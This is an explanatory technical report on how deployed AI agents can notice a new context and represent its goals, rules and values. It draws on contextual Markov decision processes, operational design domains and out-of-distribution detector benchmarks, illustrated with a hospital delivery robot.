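# How a deployed agent can detect a new context and represent the constraints, goals and values that apply in it

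## What a context is and what changes with it

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a robot that carries goods or a language model that operates a computer for someone. Developers train and test an agent under some range of conditions before they release it. If it keeps working for long, it will meet conditions outside that range. The agent or the people who run it then face two separate problems. They have to notice that the conditions have changed, and they have to work out what the agent should now try to achieve, what it must not do, and which considerations outweigh others.

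A context is the set of conditions, often not directly observed, that determine how the world responds to the agent, what people want from it and what they allow it to do. A context change is a lasting shift from one context to another, so a single odd observation, such as a ladder across a corridor, does not count. A context is new if the agent was neither trained nor tested in it before release.

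A hypothetical hospital robot delivers medicines and blood. Its makers tested it on the wards, by day and by night, among staff who had time to step aside. One evening a coach crashes nearby and the hospital declares a major incident, which starts its emergency procedure for more casualties than the normal staff can handle. A dispatcher sends the robot through the emergency department, where it has never been.

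### One decision process for each context

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, usually describe an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which has five parts: a set S of states, a set A of actions, transition probabilities P for the next state given the present state and action, a reward function R, and a distribution ρ over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. For the robot, a state could be its position, its load and the people around it, and the reward could be credit for each on-time delivery.

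Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, added a context c that selects which process the agent is in:

M(c) = (S, A, P(c), R(c), ρ(c))

In the model that Hallak and colleagues proposed, the states and actions stay the same across contexts, while the transitions, rewards and starting states may differ. Their main example was a content website whose visitors behave differently depending on their age and location. The site often does not know who is visiting and has to guess from the pages the visitor opens. One could put the visitor's age into the state instead, but age never changes during a visit, so the enlarged process would split into parts with no transitions between them. They therefore preferred a separate model for each context.

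They also assumed that the context stays fixed for a whole episode. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer et al., 2022) relaxes this assumption by letting the context change, but much more slowly than the observations do. For example, friction in a robot's joints is constant over a minute but rises slowly over months of poor maintenance.

In this literature, CMDP can stand for either a contextual or a constrained Markov decision process. The word "context" can also mean an agent's recent history, as in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where an agent with fixed parameters adapts by using its record of past transitions. That record may contain evidence about the context in the sense used here, but it is not the context itself.

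### What it costs not to know the context

A toy example from Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence*, shows the cost in its purest form. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and there are two contexts, also 0 and 1. The reward is the exclusive-or of the two: 1 if action and context differ, 0 if they match. Suppose that the contexts are equally likely and the agent cannot tell which one holds. If it picks action 1 with probability q, it earns q on average in context 0 and 1 − q in context 1. Its overall average is

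½ · q + ½ · (1 − q) = 0.5

whatever q is, so no amount of training helps. A policy that knows the context picks the opposite action and earns 1 every time.

The example is closer to real deployment when the contexts are not equally likely. If context 0 holds 95% of the time, a blind policy that always picks action 1 averages 0.95 but fails whenever context 1 holds. A good average over familiar conditions is therefore weak evidence that a policy will work in a rare or new context.

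Biedenkapp concedes that the example is exaggerated. Benjamins and colleagues give the general result. Two contexts conflict if the agent can reach the same state in both but the best action there differs. No policy that depends only on the state can be optimal in two conflicting contexts. If the contexts don't conflict, one policy can be optimal in both, and the agent doesn't need to know which context it is in.

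Their experiments suggest that conflicts are common even in simple settings. They trained one agent to balance a pole on a cart across 64 pole lengths, without telling it the length, and compared it with specialists trained on one length each. The general agent finished about 40% fewer episodes. Giving an agent the context as an extra input did not always help. It helped a simulated walker learn faster and reach better final performance in fluids of varying thickness, but it barely changed average performance on a pendulum task. So an agent that has the right information may still fail to use it well.

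An agent that plays the exclusive-or game twice in the same context can get around the problem by inferring the context from its first reward. This works only if the feedback differs between contexts, which it does not for some kinds of change.

### Constraints, objectives and value systems

The contextual Markov decision process has room for how the world behaves and for what earns reward. It has no separate place for what the agent may not do, or for the values by which people would judge its choices. For the present subject it helps to add both:

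M⁺(c) = (S, A, P(c), R(c), ρ(c), K(c), V(c))

Here K(c) is the set of constraints that apply in context c, and V(c) is the value system. This report uses the longer list only to keep the parts separate. It is not an established model, and results about the shorter list may not hold for it. Published work covers parts of it. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* tests agents on unseen problems, each with a reward, a cost and a limit on total cost. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers the narrower case where only the limit varies after training.

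An objective is what the agent is trying to bring about. The robot's objective is for each item in the queue to reach its destination on time.

A constraint is a limit that holds whatever the agent is trying to achieve. For example, the robot must not enter a room where a team is resuscitating a patient. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against relying on a reward penalty to enforce a constraint. With a penalty of 100 for a collision, an agent may still choose to collide if it expects enough reward elsewhere. Suppose the robot earns 150 points by cutting through the room and 40 by going round. With the same penalty for entering the room, the shortcut is still worth 50, so the robot takes it. A constraint rules out the shortcut, so the robot goes round however large the reward for cutting through.

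The standard formal tool for constraints is the constrained Markov decision process, which scores each kind of harm separately, sets a limit on each score, and looks for high reward only among policies that stay within the limits. Each limit usually applies to the expected total, so a limit above zero allows occasional violations. To rule out violations entirely, the limit must be zero and the scores cannot be negative. Constraints also differ in scope and origin. In the textbook's example of drones that carry network traffic, collision avoidance applies in every state, a battery reserve applies to the whole mission, and restrictions on radio spectrum may come from a regulator.

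A value system is a set of values, an ordering or weighting among them, and an account of what each requires in a given context. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a driver two routes and two values. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability; the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If efficiency counts double, the totals are

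- city: 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6
- highway: 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4

and the driver takes the highway, even though efficiency matters more to this driver and the city route is the more efficient one. A strict ranking with efficiency on top would have sent the driver through the city. Both kinds of value system are in use: *Value-based Practical Reasoning* (2022) simply ranks the values, with an example agent that places privacy below good conditions and good conditions below safety. "Efficiency matters most" is thus an incomplete description of what somebody wants.

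A change of context can alter what a value means as well as how much it matters. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that fairness may call for balanced give and take in one context and an equal distribution of workload in another. On a ward, the robot reads out the patient's name at the bedside so that the medicine reaches the right person. If it does the same in a crowded emergency department, strangers learn who is there. Privacy may be equally important in both places, but it requires the robot to act differently.

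Researchers divide constraints, goals and values in different ways. According to *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), most reinforcement-learning work on value alignment has an agent maximise some non-moral reward under ethical constraints. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, whose work it discusses, instead treat the agent's own objective as one value among others, the "value of achievement", and never rank it first. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues reviewed 172 papers for *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) and found that definitions of value alignment itself were diverse and often shallow. The three-way split is therefore a choice, and it is useful because the three can change separately. For example, a dispatcher can reorder the queue without changing any rules, and a new rule can arrive while the queue stays as it was.

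### Four kinds of change

| | On the wards, as tested | In the emergency department, during the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Even lighting, few people | Portable lamps, crowds, trolleys |
| Dynamics | Dry floor, short stopping distance | Wet floor, long stopping distance |
| What people want | Scheduled medicines first | Blood for casualties first |
| What the rules allow | Any public corridor | Any public corridor except the one reserved for stretchers |

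When the inputs change, the robot may meet states that it never met in tests, such as a dense crowd, or the same state may look different. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the second case an observation-mechanism shift, meaning that the probability of an observation given the same underlying state has changed. For example, a portable lamp may change how an empty corridor looks to the robot, but the right action there stays the same.

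When the dynamics change, the same action in the same state has a different result. On a wet floor, for example, the robot's usual brake command stops it half a metre beyond where it would stop on a dry floor. The taxonomy distinguishes this from a change in the agent itself, such as when engineers compress its policy to run on cheaper hardware. The robot then acts differently even though its environment has not changed.

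What people want can change while an agent's actions have the same effects as before. In an example from Benjamins and colleagues, an agent crosses an empty grid towards a goal on its right, and then the goal is on its left. Each move still works the same way, but the moves that used to earn reward now lose it. An agent that misses such a change may keep pursuing the old goal competently.

The fourth kind, a change in what the rules allow, is the hardest to see. A three-state example from the same paper helps show why. In the original version, an action leads to state 1 and earns 10. In a second version, it leads to state 2 and earns 1. In a third, it leads to state 1 but earns only 1. An agent that tracks where it ends up will notice the second version, and one that tracks its rewards will notice both the second and the third. We can add a fourth version, in which the action still leads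 to state 1 and earns 10, but somebody has forbidden state 1. The agent's record of states and rewards is then the same as in the original.

The corridor that staff are keeping clear for stretchers is such a case. It is dry, well lit and empty, and it is the robot's fastest route. To the robot's sensors, it looks more like a ward than any other part of the department does. Out-of-distribution detection, which scores inputs by how unlike the training data they are, would not flag the corridor and might even steer the robot into it.

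Real rules change in the same way. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that limits on water or nitrogen for a crop can vary with the regulations. Soil sensors won't necessarily register such a change.

Oren and Meneguzzi (2020) observe in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* that many systems that reason about norms assume a fixed set of rules that every newcomer knows immediately. When that assumption doesn't hold, an agent needs a way to identify the rules, or it risks breaking them unknowingly.

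Other agents are one source of evidence about which norms apply. *NormGym* (2026) places a newcomer in a simulated community with a hidden norm, such as which locations an agent may enter. Neither physical barriers nor the newcomer's task enforces the norm, so the newcomer has to infer it from how the others behave and from public sanctions for violations. If nobody else is in the corridor and nobody objects, the agent lacks that evidence too.

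Research on context has focused heavily on changes that have physical effects. Of the 145 adjustable context features that Benjamins and colleagues counted in their benchmark library, 99% affected the dynamics and 4% the reward, with some affecting both. So success on benchmarks like these is poor evidence that an agent would notice a new rule.

### Contexts that the world imposes and contexts that the agent produces

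Biedenkapp sorts contexts by where they come from. Allogenic contexts come from the environment, and the agent can observe or infer them but cannot influence them. Examples are gravity, the strength of the agent's motors and the layout of a building. They mostly stay constant but occasionally change abruptly, such as when a robot steps off a pavement onto grass. Autogenic contexts arise from the agent's own behaviour or internal state, such as its battery level, the wear on its joints or the sub-task it has set itself. They change gradually, faster than allogenic contexts but more slowly than the raw observations.

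The distinction matters for detection because a method tuned to sudden jumps can miss a slow drift. It also matters for diagnosis because a monitor that tracks only journey times could attribute a delay to a change in the hospital when the delivery robot has slowed down to save its battery.

Some contexts can be seen as either imposed on the learning agent or partly created by it, depending on the point of view, as Biedenkapp acknowledges. Other agents are part of the imposed context if they follow their plans regardless of the learning agent, but if they react to it, it partly creates the context. For example, nurses who step aside for the robot make the corridor easier for it to cross, though they may stop doing so during a major incident.

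Biedenkapp also proposes extending the idea of context beyond physical quantities to include roles, resources, regulations and customs. A football defender with the ball in front of an empty goal should, for that moment, play as an attacker, and a gardening robot should use less water in a drought. A self-driving car has no general speed limit on some stretches of the German Autobahn, but must obey one as soon as it crosses the border. Yielding that seems polite in one country can look like dangerous hesitation in the next. He argues that training on human feedback, which exposes an agent to such preferences only indirectly, is not enough, and that the agent's behaviour should depend on them explicitly.

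The hospital's major incident is an abstract context of this sort. It begins when a manager declares it, which changes priorities and access rules before the first casualty arrives. The robot could learn of it from a message, or perhaps infer it from what the staff do. *Contextual Intelligence* is a position paper without experiments, so its case for abstract contexts rests on examples like these. It also leaves open how to encode a role or a regulation so that an agent can learn from it.

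## Writing down which situations were tested

A situation is new only relative to the situations in which the developers trained or tested the agent, so somebody has to keep a record of those. The training data cannot fully replace this record. For example, if the hospital robot's training images include a few corridors of the emergency department, a detector that compares camera images with training images may classify the department as familiar even though nobody has tested the robot there.

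An alarm from such a detector is also ambiguous. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign reader built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the system was designed for. A rare European sign is within them, but the model may not have learned it because few training images show it. A detector may flag both signs as unusual. Developers need a written account of the intended conditions to tell the two cases apart, and a record of tests to see whether anyone checked the rare sign.

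### The operational design domain

Makers of automated vehicles call their written account an operational design domain. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* takes its definition from J3016, a standard of the engineering association SAE. It covers the operating conditions for which developers specifically designed a vehicle or one of its driving features. Under this guidance, developers must show that the vehicle drives safely in those conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If they cannot, they may have to restrict the conditions further.

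The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) specifies how to write the conditions down in ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), also known as ISO 34503. It divides them into three groups:

- scenery elements, which stay in place, such as roads, junctions and traffic lights
- environmental conditions, such as rain, light and the quality of the data connection
- dynamic elements, meaning other traffic and the vehicle itself

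Each group has finer attributes, whose boundaries must be measurable. If a vehicle can handle only light rain, its developers should write "less than 2.5 mm per hour", because a broad entry such as "rain" includes a downpour. Entries can also depend on one another. In one of ISO's examples, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain.

ISO applies a similar rule to places, under which everything inside a listed zone belongs to the domain unless the developers explicitly exclude it. If the robot's makers listed "all public corridors", the domain would therefore include the corridor that staff keep clear for stretchers during a major incident.

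*A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) uses a shorter format that reduces a vehicle's domain to one line of six codes, starting with the country and the kinds of road user. This makes vehicles easy to compare, but a monitor that checks whether the current rain is too heavy needs a measurable limit.

An operational design domain describes the conditions a vehicle is designed to operate in, but developers may not have tested all of them. ISO therefore requires developers to compare their test scenarios with the domain to see how much of it the tests cover. It also recommends tests that cross the domain's boundary and tests outside it, for example to check that the vehicle does not start where it should not drive.

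During a journey, the vehicle compares the conditions around it with the domain, though in trials a safety operator or dispatcher may do this instead. ISO says the monitoring should predict an exit from the domain early enough for the vehicle to stop safely, ask a person to take over or continue with reduced capability. ISO does not set requirements for the monitoring itself, so developers have to decide how to measure each attribute and how much warning is enough.

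The level of automation determines what must happen when a system leaves its domain. J3016 (*Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, published jointly by ISO and SAE, 2021) defines levels from 0 to 5. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over, and the system can keep driving for at least several seconds after asking them to. At Level 4, the system must be able to reach a stable stop without help, for instance by parking on the shoulder. Developers design a Level 5 system to drive everywhere, so it has no domain to leave.

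### How much a test plan covers

Suppose the robot's makers record five attributes (ward, time of day, load, floor and number of people nearby), each with four values. This gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Instead of testing them all, the makers can use an orthogonal design with 16 tests, in which every pair of values from two different attributes occurs equally often. Each cell below is one test and gives the load, floor and number of people nearby.

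| | Morning | Afternoon | Evening | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical | medicines, vinyl, 0 | blood, carpet, 3 | both, ramp, 1 | empty, tile, 2 |
| Maternity | blood, tile, 1 | medicines, ramp, 2 | empty, carpet, 0 | both, vinyl, 3 |
| Children's | both, carpet, 2 | empty, vinyl, 1 | medicines, tile, 3 | blood, ramp, 0 |
| Stroke | empty, ramp, 3 | both, tile, 0 | blood, vinyl, 2 | medicines, carpet, 1 |

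There are 10 ways to choose two of the five attributes, and each choice has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values:

10 × 16 = 160 pairs

Each test contains 10 pairs, so 16 tests contain 160, and in this plan no pair occurs twice. The plan therefore covers every pair exactly once. There are also 10 ways to choose three attributes, but now each choice has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 triples of values:

10 × 64 = 640 triples

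Each test contains 10 triples, so the plan covers only 160 of the 640.

One of the missing triples is blood, ramp and three people. The robot has carried blood on a ramp at night on the children's ward, met three people on a ramp in the morning on the stroke ward, and carried blood past three people in the afternoon on the surgical ward. It has never carried blood past three people on a ramp. It can brake gently on an empty ramp to protect the blood, and it can stop quickly for people on a level floor. But no test has shown that it can stop quickly on a ramp without damaging the blood, which it may have to do when the ramp is crowded.

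The other 1,008 combinations are untested, although the plan covers every value and every pair of values in them. A monitor that checks values only singly or in pairs would find nothing new in any of these combinations. The makers should record each complete combination they tested, because a list of tested values would not show which combinations are missing. A monitor can then find the smallest group of current values that never occurred together in a test. That group has three values on the crowded ramp and one in the emergency department, because the department is not among the four wards.

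A larger plan of 64 well-chosen tests covers all 640 combinations of three values, but only 320 of the 1,280 combinations of four. Covering all 1,280 takes 256 tests.

Even a covered combination may be unsafe, because a robot that fails there half the time still has an even chance of passing a single test. The calculation also treats all combinations as equally important. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) says that nobody can enumerate every driving situation, and its first requirement is that the tests cover all essential scenarios in the original design. Car makers often organise this work with classification trees, which the paper describes as too simple for a domain as complex as driving. Deciding which scenarios are essential still takes judgement, and a major incident at a hospital is easy to leave out because it is rare.

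### A record for software agents

Road surface and weather don't apply to a language-model agent, but its developers still need to define its scope. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025), a survey, treats this as a step to take before judging how well an agent generalises. It notes that the meaning of generalising differs substantially between studies of household agents. One study may concern handling objects indoors, and another finding the way around a home.

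Suppose that the hospital also uses a language-model agent to order medicines. At least five attributes are worth recording:

| Attribute | In the tests | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Systems it can reach | A copy of the stock database | The live database and a supplier's website |
| Permissions | Read stock levels, draft orders | Place orders and spend money |
| People affected | None | Patients, pharmacists, the supplier |
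| Whether actions can be undone | Yes, by resetting the copy | Not once the medicine has arrived and someone has used it |
| Who gives instructions | The test team | Pharmacists, and perhaps outsiders who write to the agent by email |

These attributes matter because the agent's inputs can be the same in both columns. The stock levels and the order form may look identical, but a click that used to change a test file now spends the hospital's money. The coverage problem also applies here, because the developers may have tested the agent with emails from outsiders, with permission to spend and with irreversible actions, but never with all three together. When all three are present, a fraudulent email could lead to an irreversible purchase.

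None of the published proposals for such a record is an established standard for language-model agents. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, extended the operational design domain from vehicles to AI systems in general. Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that nobody can evaluate its risks without first stating where it will operate. By comparison, aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle.

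Khlaaf's record has five categories: the field of application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age or race, and assets such as data or money. Assessors consider every category for each hazard. For a skin-cancer classifier that may miss cancers on darker skin, they would enter, in order, human health, end users, training data, race and data. This process suits an assessment before release better than monitoring afterwards. The baseline categories don't include whether an action can be undone, but Khlaaf encourages users to add their own.

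The proposal closest to a runtime monitor comes from Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. They define the operational design domain of a language-model agent as a certified subset of all the states of the world that it could reach. The definition has five dimensions:

- physical, such as the layout of a building and its obstacles
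- perceptual, such as visibility and working sensors
- contextual, such as the time of day, occupancy and access restrictions
- governance, such as who may authorise an action
- social or normative, such as privacy constraints

The agent's monitor first checks whether the current state is inside the domain. If it is, the monitor sets an "autonomy envelope", which specifies the level of autonomy, the permitted actions and tools, and the longest stretch of work before a checkpoint. In the paper's example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18. Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so the monitor blocks that visit. The corridor to Room 12 is poorly lit but still inside the domain, so the robot may use it at limited speed.

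The access, governance and social entries record a change of rules more directly than the three groups in ISO's scheme do, but somebody must still supply the rule. Bensalem and colleagues also point out that a replacement language model needs new estimates of how reliably it meets its safety requirements, so a test record should name the model version. An agent that uses a language model can produce different plans from the same instruction on different runs, so one test per combination is even weaker evidence for it than for the delivery robot.

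*Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) divides an agent's working domain differently, into the knowledge it reasons from, the tools it acts through, and the verification and approval of its actions. Verification and approval are a useful addition to the table above, because tests in which a pharmacist approved every order reveal little about an agent that orders without approval. Khlaaf's paper and the one by Bensalem and colleagues are position papers, so they rely on argument and examples. Neither measures whether a deployed agent with a record of tested situations notices more changes than one without it.

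### Missing attributes and false entries

The record can fail because it lacks an attribute that matters. For example, the robot's five attributes do not include lighting or access rules, so a comparison with the record during the major incident would miss both the portable lamps and the reservation of the stretcher corridor. A detector that works directly on camera images could still react to the lamps, but not to the reservation, because the images do not show it. A detector can therefore catch the effects of a missing attribute only if they appear in something it measures.

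A checklist makes omissions less likely. *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* (Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) sorts the reasons robots need to adapt into six categories: knowledge, perception, actuation, system, mission and environment. Checking the delivery robot's record against these categories shows that it has no entry for worn brakes, a dirty camera or a reordered queue. But no checklist makes the record complete. ISO accepts that in practice an operational design domain will not cover every attribute or occurrence where the vehicle operates, which is one reason it asks for fallback manoeuvres.

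The record also fails if an entry is false. Suppose the makers list a test on a ramp, but the test team used a level corridor. A monitor that relies on the entry will treat ramps as tested. A detector built from the robot's real sensor data may still raise an alarm on the first ramp, because that data includes no slopes.

An entry about the present can be false too. If a dispatcher reports a dry floor and the wheels slip, the robot has evidence against the report. If the ordering agent's instructions wrongly describe the live database as a copy, the agent may have no such evidence until a delivery arrives, because a copy would return the same stock levels. Some 2026 evaluations had a similar error in their instructions, which said that the models had no internet access when they did.

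A detector can expose a false entry only if a measurement independent of the entry contradicts it. For a software agent, the operators can get such measurements by reading permissions from the access-control system and testing network connections themselves before the agent starts. Whether an action can be undone is harder to measure, because the only direct test is to perform the action and try to reverse it. The operators should run that test on a copy of the system, and the result applies to the live system only as far as the copy behaves like it.

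## Scoring how unusual the current situation is

An out-of-distribution detector works from the agent's own readings, unlike a test record. Developers fit it to reference data, usually recordings of the finished agent in familiar conditions. At each later step, the detector computes a score that should be higher for more unusual readings, and it raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold the developers chose.

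### Four ways to compute a score

The formulas below come from Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a comparison of detectors for reinforcement-learning agents.

The simplest score is the distance between a reading x and the average of the reference data. Some quantities vary more than others, and some vary together, so the Mahalanobis distance corrects for both:

z = (x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ)

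Here μ is the mean of the reference readings, Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how the quantities vary singly and together, and λI is a small correction that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose the delivery robot logs its speed and its stopping distance. On the wards the two have a correlation of 0.9, because a faster robot needs more distance to stop. If both readings are one standard deviation above average, the score (ignoring λ) is about 1. If speed is one standard deviation below average and stopping distance is one standard deviation above, the score is 20, because the combination is unusual even though each reading is ordinary by itself. A wet floor could produce this combination.

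The Mahalanobis distance treats the reference data as a single oval cloud, which can mislead. Say the robot travels at 0.3 metres per second in half of the reference data, when people are about, and at 1.2 in the other half. The mean is 0.75, a speed at which it never travelled, yet a reading of 0.75 has a distance of zero. Kernel density estimation avoids this by placing a small hump on each of the n reference readings and adding up the humps:

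p̂(x) = (1 / (n hᵈ)) Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

z = −log(p̂(x) + ε)

K is the shape of a hump, h is its width, d is the number of quantities in a reading, and ε is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. With bell-shaped humps and h = 0.1, a speed of 0.75 scores 8.7 and a speed of 0.3 scores −0.7. As d grows, the reference readings become sparse and the method works less well, so it suits readings of a few quantities better than camera images.

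Distance and density scores both respond to changed inputs. They respond to changed dynamics only if x includes the results of the agent's actions, such as the stopping distance, or if the change leads the agent into unfamiliar states.

The other two scores require a transition model, which is a learned prediction of the next state from the present state and action. For ensemble disagreement, developers train M transition models on different random samples of the reference data. The score is the spread of their predictions ŝ⁽ᵐ⁾ around the mean prediction s̄:

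z = (1/M) Σₘ ‖ŝ⁽ᵐ⁾ − s̄‖²

On a ward, five models might predict that the robot will stop after 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 metres. On a ramp steeper than any in the data, they might predict 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 metres, which gives a score 500 times as high. The robot can compute the score before it moves because the formula does not use the actual next state. For the same reason, the score does not detect a wet floor that looks dry. All five models predict about half a metre there, so the score stays low however far the robot slides.

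Transition-model error compares the predictions with what happened. The version in the benchmark is a probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, or PEDM. Each of its M models gives a probability distribution over next states, the detector draws K guesses from each distribution, and the score is the error of the best guess:

z = minₘ,ₖ ‖sₜ₊₁ − ŝ⁽ᵐ,ᵏ⁾‖²

If the robot stops after 1 metre and the best guess was 0.51 metres, the score is the squared error, 0.49², or about 0.24. On a dry floor it would be close to zero. This score can reveal changed dynamics even when every state looks ordinary, but only after the robot has acted. A large error also may not mean the context is new, because some outcomes are hard to predict in any context, such as how far a swing door opens when the robot pushes it.

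None of the four scores responds to a change in what people want or what the rules allow, unless the readings change as well.

### Eight detectors and nine faults

Mittag and colleagues tested these four scores and four others on LunarLander, a simulation in which an agent lands a small spacecraft. The state has eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one for tilt, one for speed of rotation, and two for whether each leg touches the ground. The agent can fire the left, main or right engine or do nothing. They trained one agent until it landed well, froze it, and fitted every detector to 30 clean runs of up to 500 steps. For each of nine faults, they then collected 20 runs in which the fault began at step 166, which left 334 steps for a detector to raise an alarm.

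AUROC measures how well each detector ranks cases. It is the chance that the detector gives a random abnormal case a higher score than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Detection delay is the number of steps from the start of the fault to the first alarm after it. If there was no alarm, the delay is counted as the full 334 steps.

| Fault | What changes | Best detector | Its AUROC | Its delay |
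|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Random noise on all readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Dropout | Readings drop to zero at random | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Correlation break | Some readings appear in shuffled order | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Regime switch | Readings shift and spread out | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Observation delay | Readings are up to 10 steps old | Transition model | 0.697 | 322.8 |
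| Stuck actuator | The craft repeats an earlier engine action | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Scaled dynamics | Every movement is larger | Transition model | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Action-tied dynamics | Movements are larger only when the main engine fires | Transition model | 0.636 | 334.0 |
| Gradual drift | Movements grow over 200 steps | Transition model | 0.869 | 326.1 |

The first five faults alter the recording of a finished run. The last four alter the simulation during the flight, so the agent's later actions respond to them.

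Faults that visibly distort the readings are easy to find. Observation delay is harder to detect, because a reading from a few steps ago is still plausible. Perhaps surprisingly, the density score detects a stuck actuator better than the transition model does. Mittag and colleagues explain that the fault soon pushes the craft into unusual states, which the density score detects without identifying the broken part. Larger faults are also easier to detect. The transition model's AUROC for scaled dynamics was only 0.608 when movements were 15% larger, and reached 0.927 when they were 120% larger.

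The poor result for the action-tied fault may partly reflect how the benchmark labels the data. Every step after the fault begins counts as abnormal, including the steps on which the main engine is off and the craft moves normally. If the engine fires on a share f of the steps, a detector that catches all of those and guesses on the others has an AUROC of

f + (1 − f) · 0.5 = 0.5 + f/2

If f is one quarter, that is 0.625. The benchmark paper does not report f, so this is only a possible explanation. Operators should still expect such faults to be hard to detect. For example, a delivery robot whose left wheel slips only on left turns will look normal in a straight corridor.

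This table shows the averages over all nine faults. The last column is the false-positive rate, the share of clean steps that would raise an alarm if the threshold were low enough to catch 95% of the abnormal ones.

| Detector | AUROC | Delay in steps | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition model (PEDM) | 0.874 | 271.9 | 0.378 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 49.2 | 0.384 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 163.1 | 0.609 |
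| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 131.6 | 0.642 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 130.3 | 0.668 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 108.9 | 0.743 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 261.6 | 0.742 |
| Cumulative sum | 0.495 | 145.5 | 0.806 |

Time-series features are statistics such as the mean and slope over a moving window. An autoencoder compresses a reading, reconstructs it, and uses the reconstruction error as its score. Lyapunov divergence measures how fast similar stretches of flight move apart. A cumulative sum adds up small deviations over time. The figures all come from one task and one trained agent, and Mittag and colleagues present them as a demonstration of the benchmark rather than a general ranking of detectors.

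### Why the best ranking came with the slowest alarm

The transition model had the highest AUROC and the longest delay. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas an alarm depends on whether a score exceeds a threshold. Suppose a detector gives scores of 2, 3, 2 and 4 on four clean steps and 5, 6, 5 and 7 on four faulty ones. Every faulty score is higher than every clean one, so the AUROC is 1.0, but if the threshold is 9, the detector never raises an alarm.

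Similarly, the benchmark set the transition model's threshold at the highest score the model had produced on held-out clean data, so one unusually bad prediction could make every later fault harder to detect. Most of the other detectors used a high percentile of the clean scores. For scaled dynamics, time-series features ranked almost as well as the transition model (0.899 against 0.927) but raised the alarm after 26.9 steps instead of 297.3. The developers could lower the transition model's threshold, but a threshold that catches 95% of abnormal steps also flags more than a third of the clean ones (last column of the table).

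A short detection delay can also be misleading. The cumulative sum detected the action-tied fault fastest, at 145.9 steps, but its AUROC there was 0.470, slightly worse than guessing, so its alarms may have been unrelated to the fault.

### A detector that had learned to tell the time

Comparing a detector's scores before and after a fault within the same run can overstate how well it detects faults. Lyapunov divergence had an average AUROC of 0.901 on this test. But when Mittag and colleagues applied the same before-and-after labels to clean runs, in which nothing happened at step 166, its AUROC was still 0.812. Its scores rise during any normal flight, so it was mostly distinguishing late steps from early ones.

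They corrected for this by pairing each faulty run with a clean run from the same random seed and comparing the two at the same time step. Lyapunov divergence's AUROC fell to 0.539, and the transition model's fell from 0.935 to 0.874. The tables above use the corrected figures.

The correction can be used only in evaluation, because a deployed agent has no clean twin. A deployed detector can approximate the correction by comparing each score with the usual score at that point in an episode. This is easy if every episode follows the same course, as in moon landings. The delivery robot's journeys vary in length and route, so its makers would have to decide what counts as the same point in two journeys.

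### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a known false alarm rate. In its usual form, the developers compute scores on familiar data that they did not use to fit the detector, then choose a threshold that only 5% of those scores exceed. About 5% of later familiar cases should then raise an alarm, provided that they resemble the data used to set the threshold. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the detector will catch anything new, because the developers set the threshold using only familiar cases.

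Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, claim a guarantee of the second kind. They train five networks (conditional variational autoencoders) to compress and reconstruct the next state, given the present one. A transition that was rare in training should have a large reconstruction error. The user picks δ, and the threshold is set so that a share δ of the errors on familiar transitions fall below it. The detector raises an alarm if all five errors are at or above the threshold. Prashant and colleagues say this guarantees that it catches a share 1 − δ of out-of-distribution transitions.

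With δ = 0.05, only 5% of familiar errors lie below the threshold, so new transitions will usually exceed it if they are at least as hard to reconstruct as familiar ones. Calibration on the training environment cannot verify this assumption about the new context. A new context could be easier to reconstruct than the old one, for example if the agent moves from a crowded corridor to an empty one.

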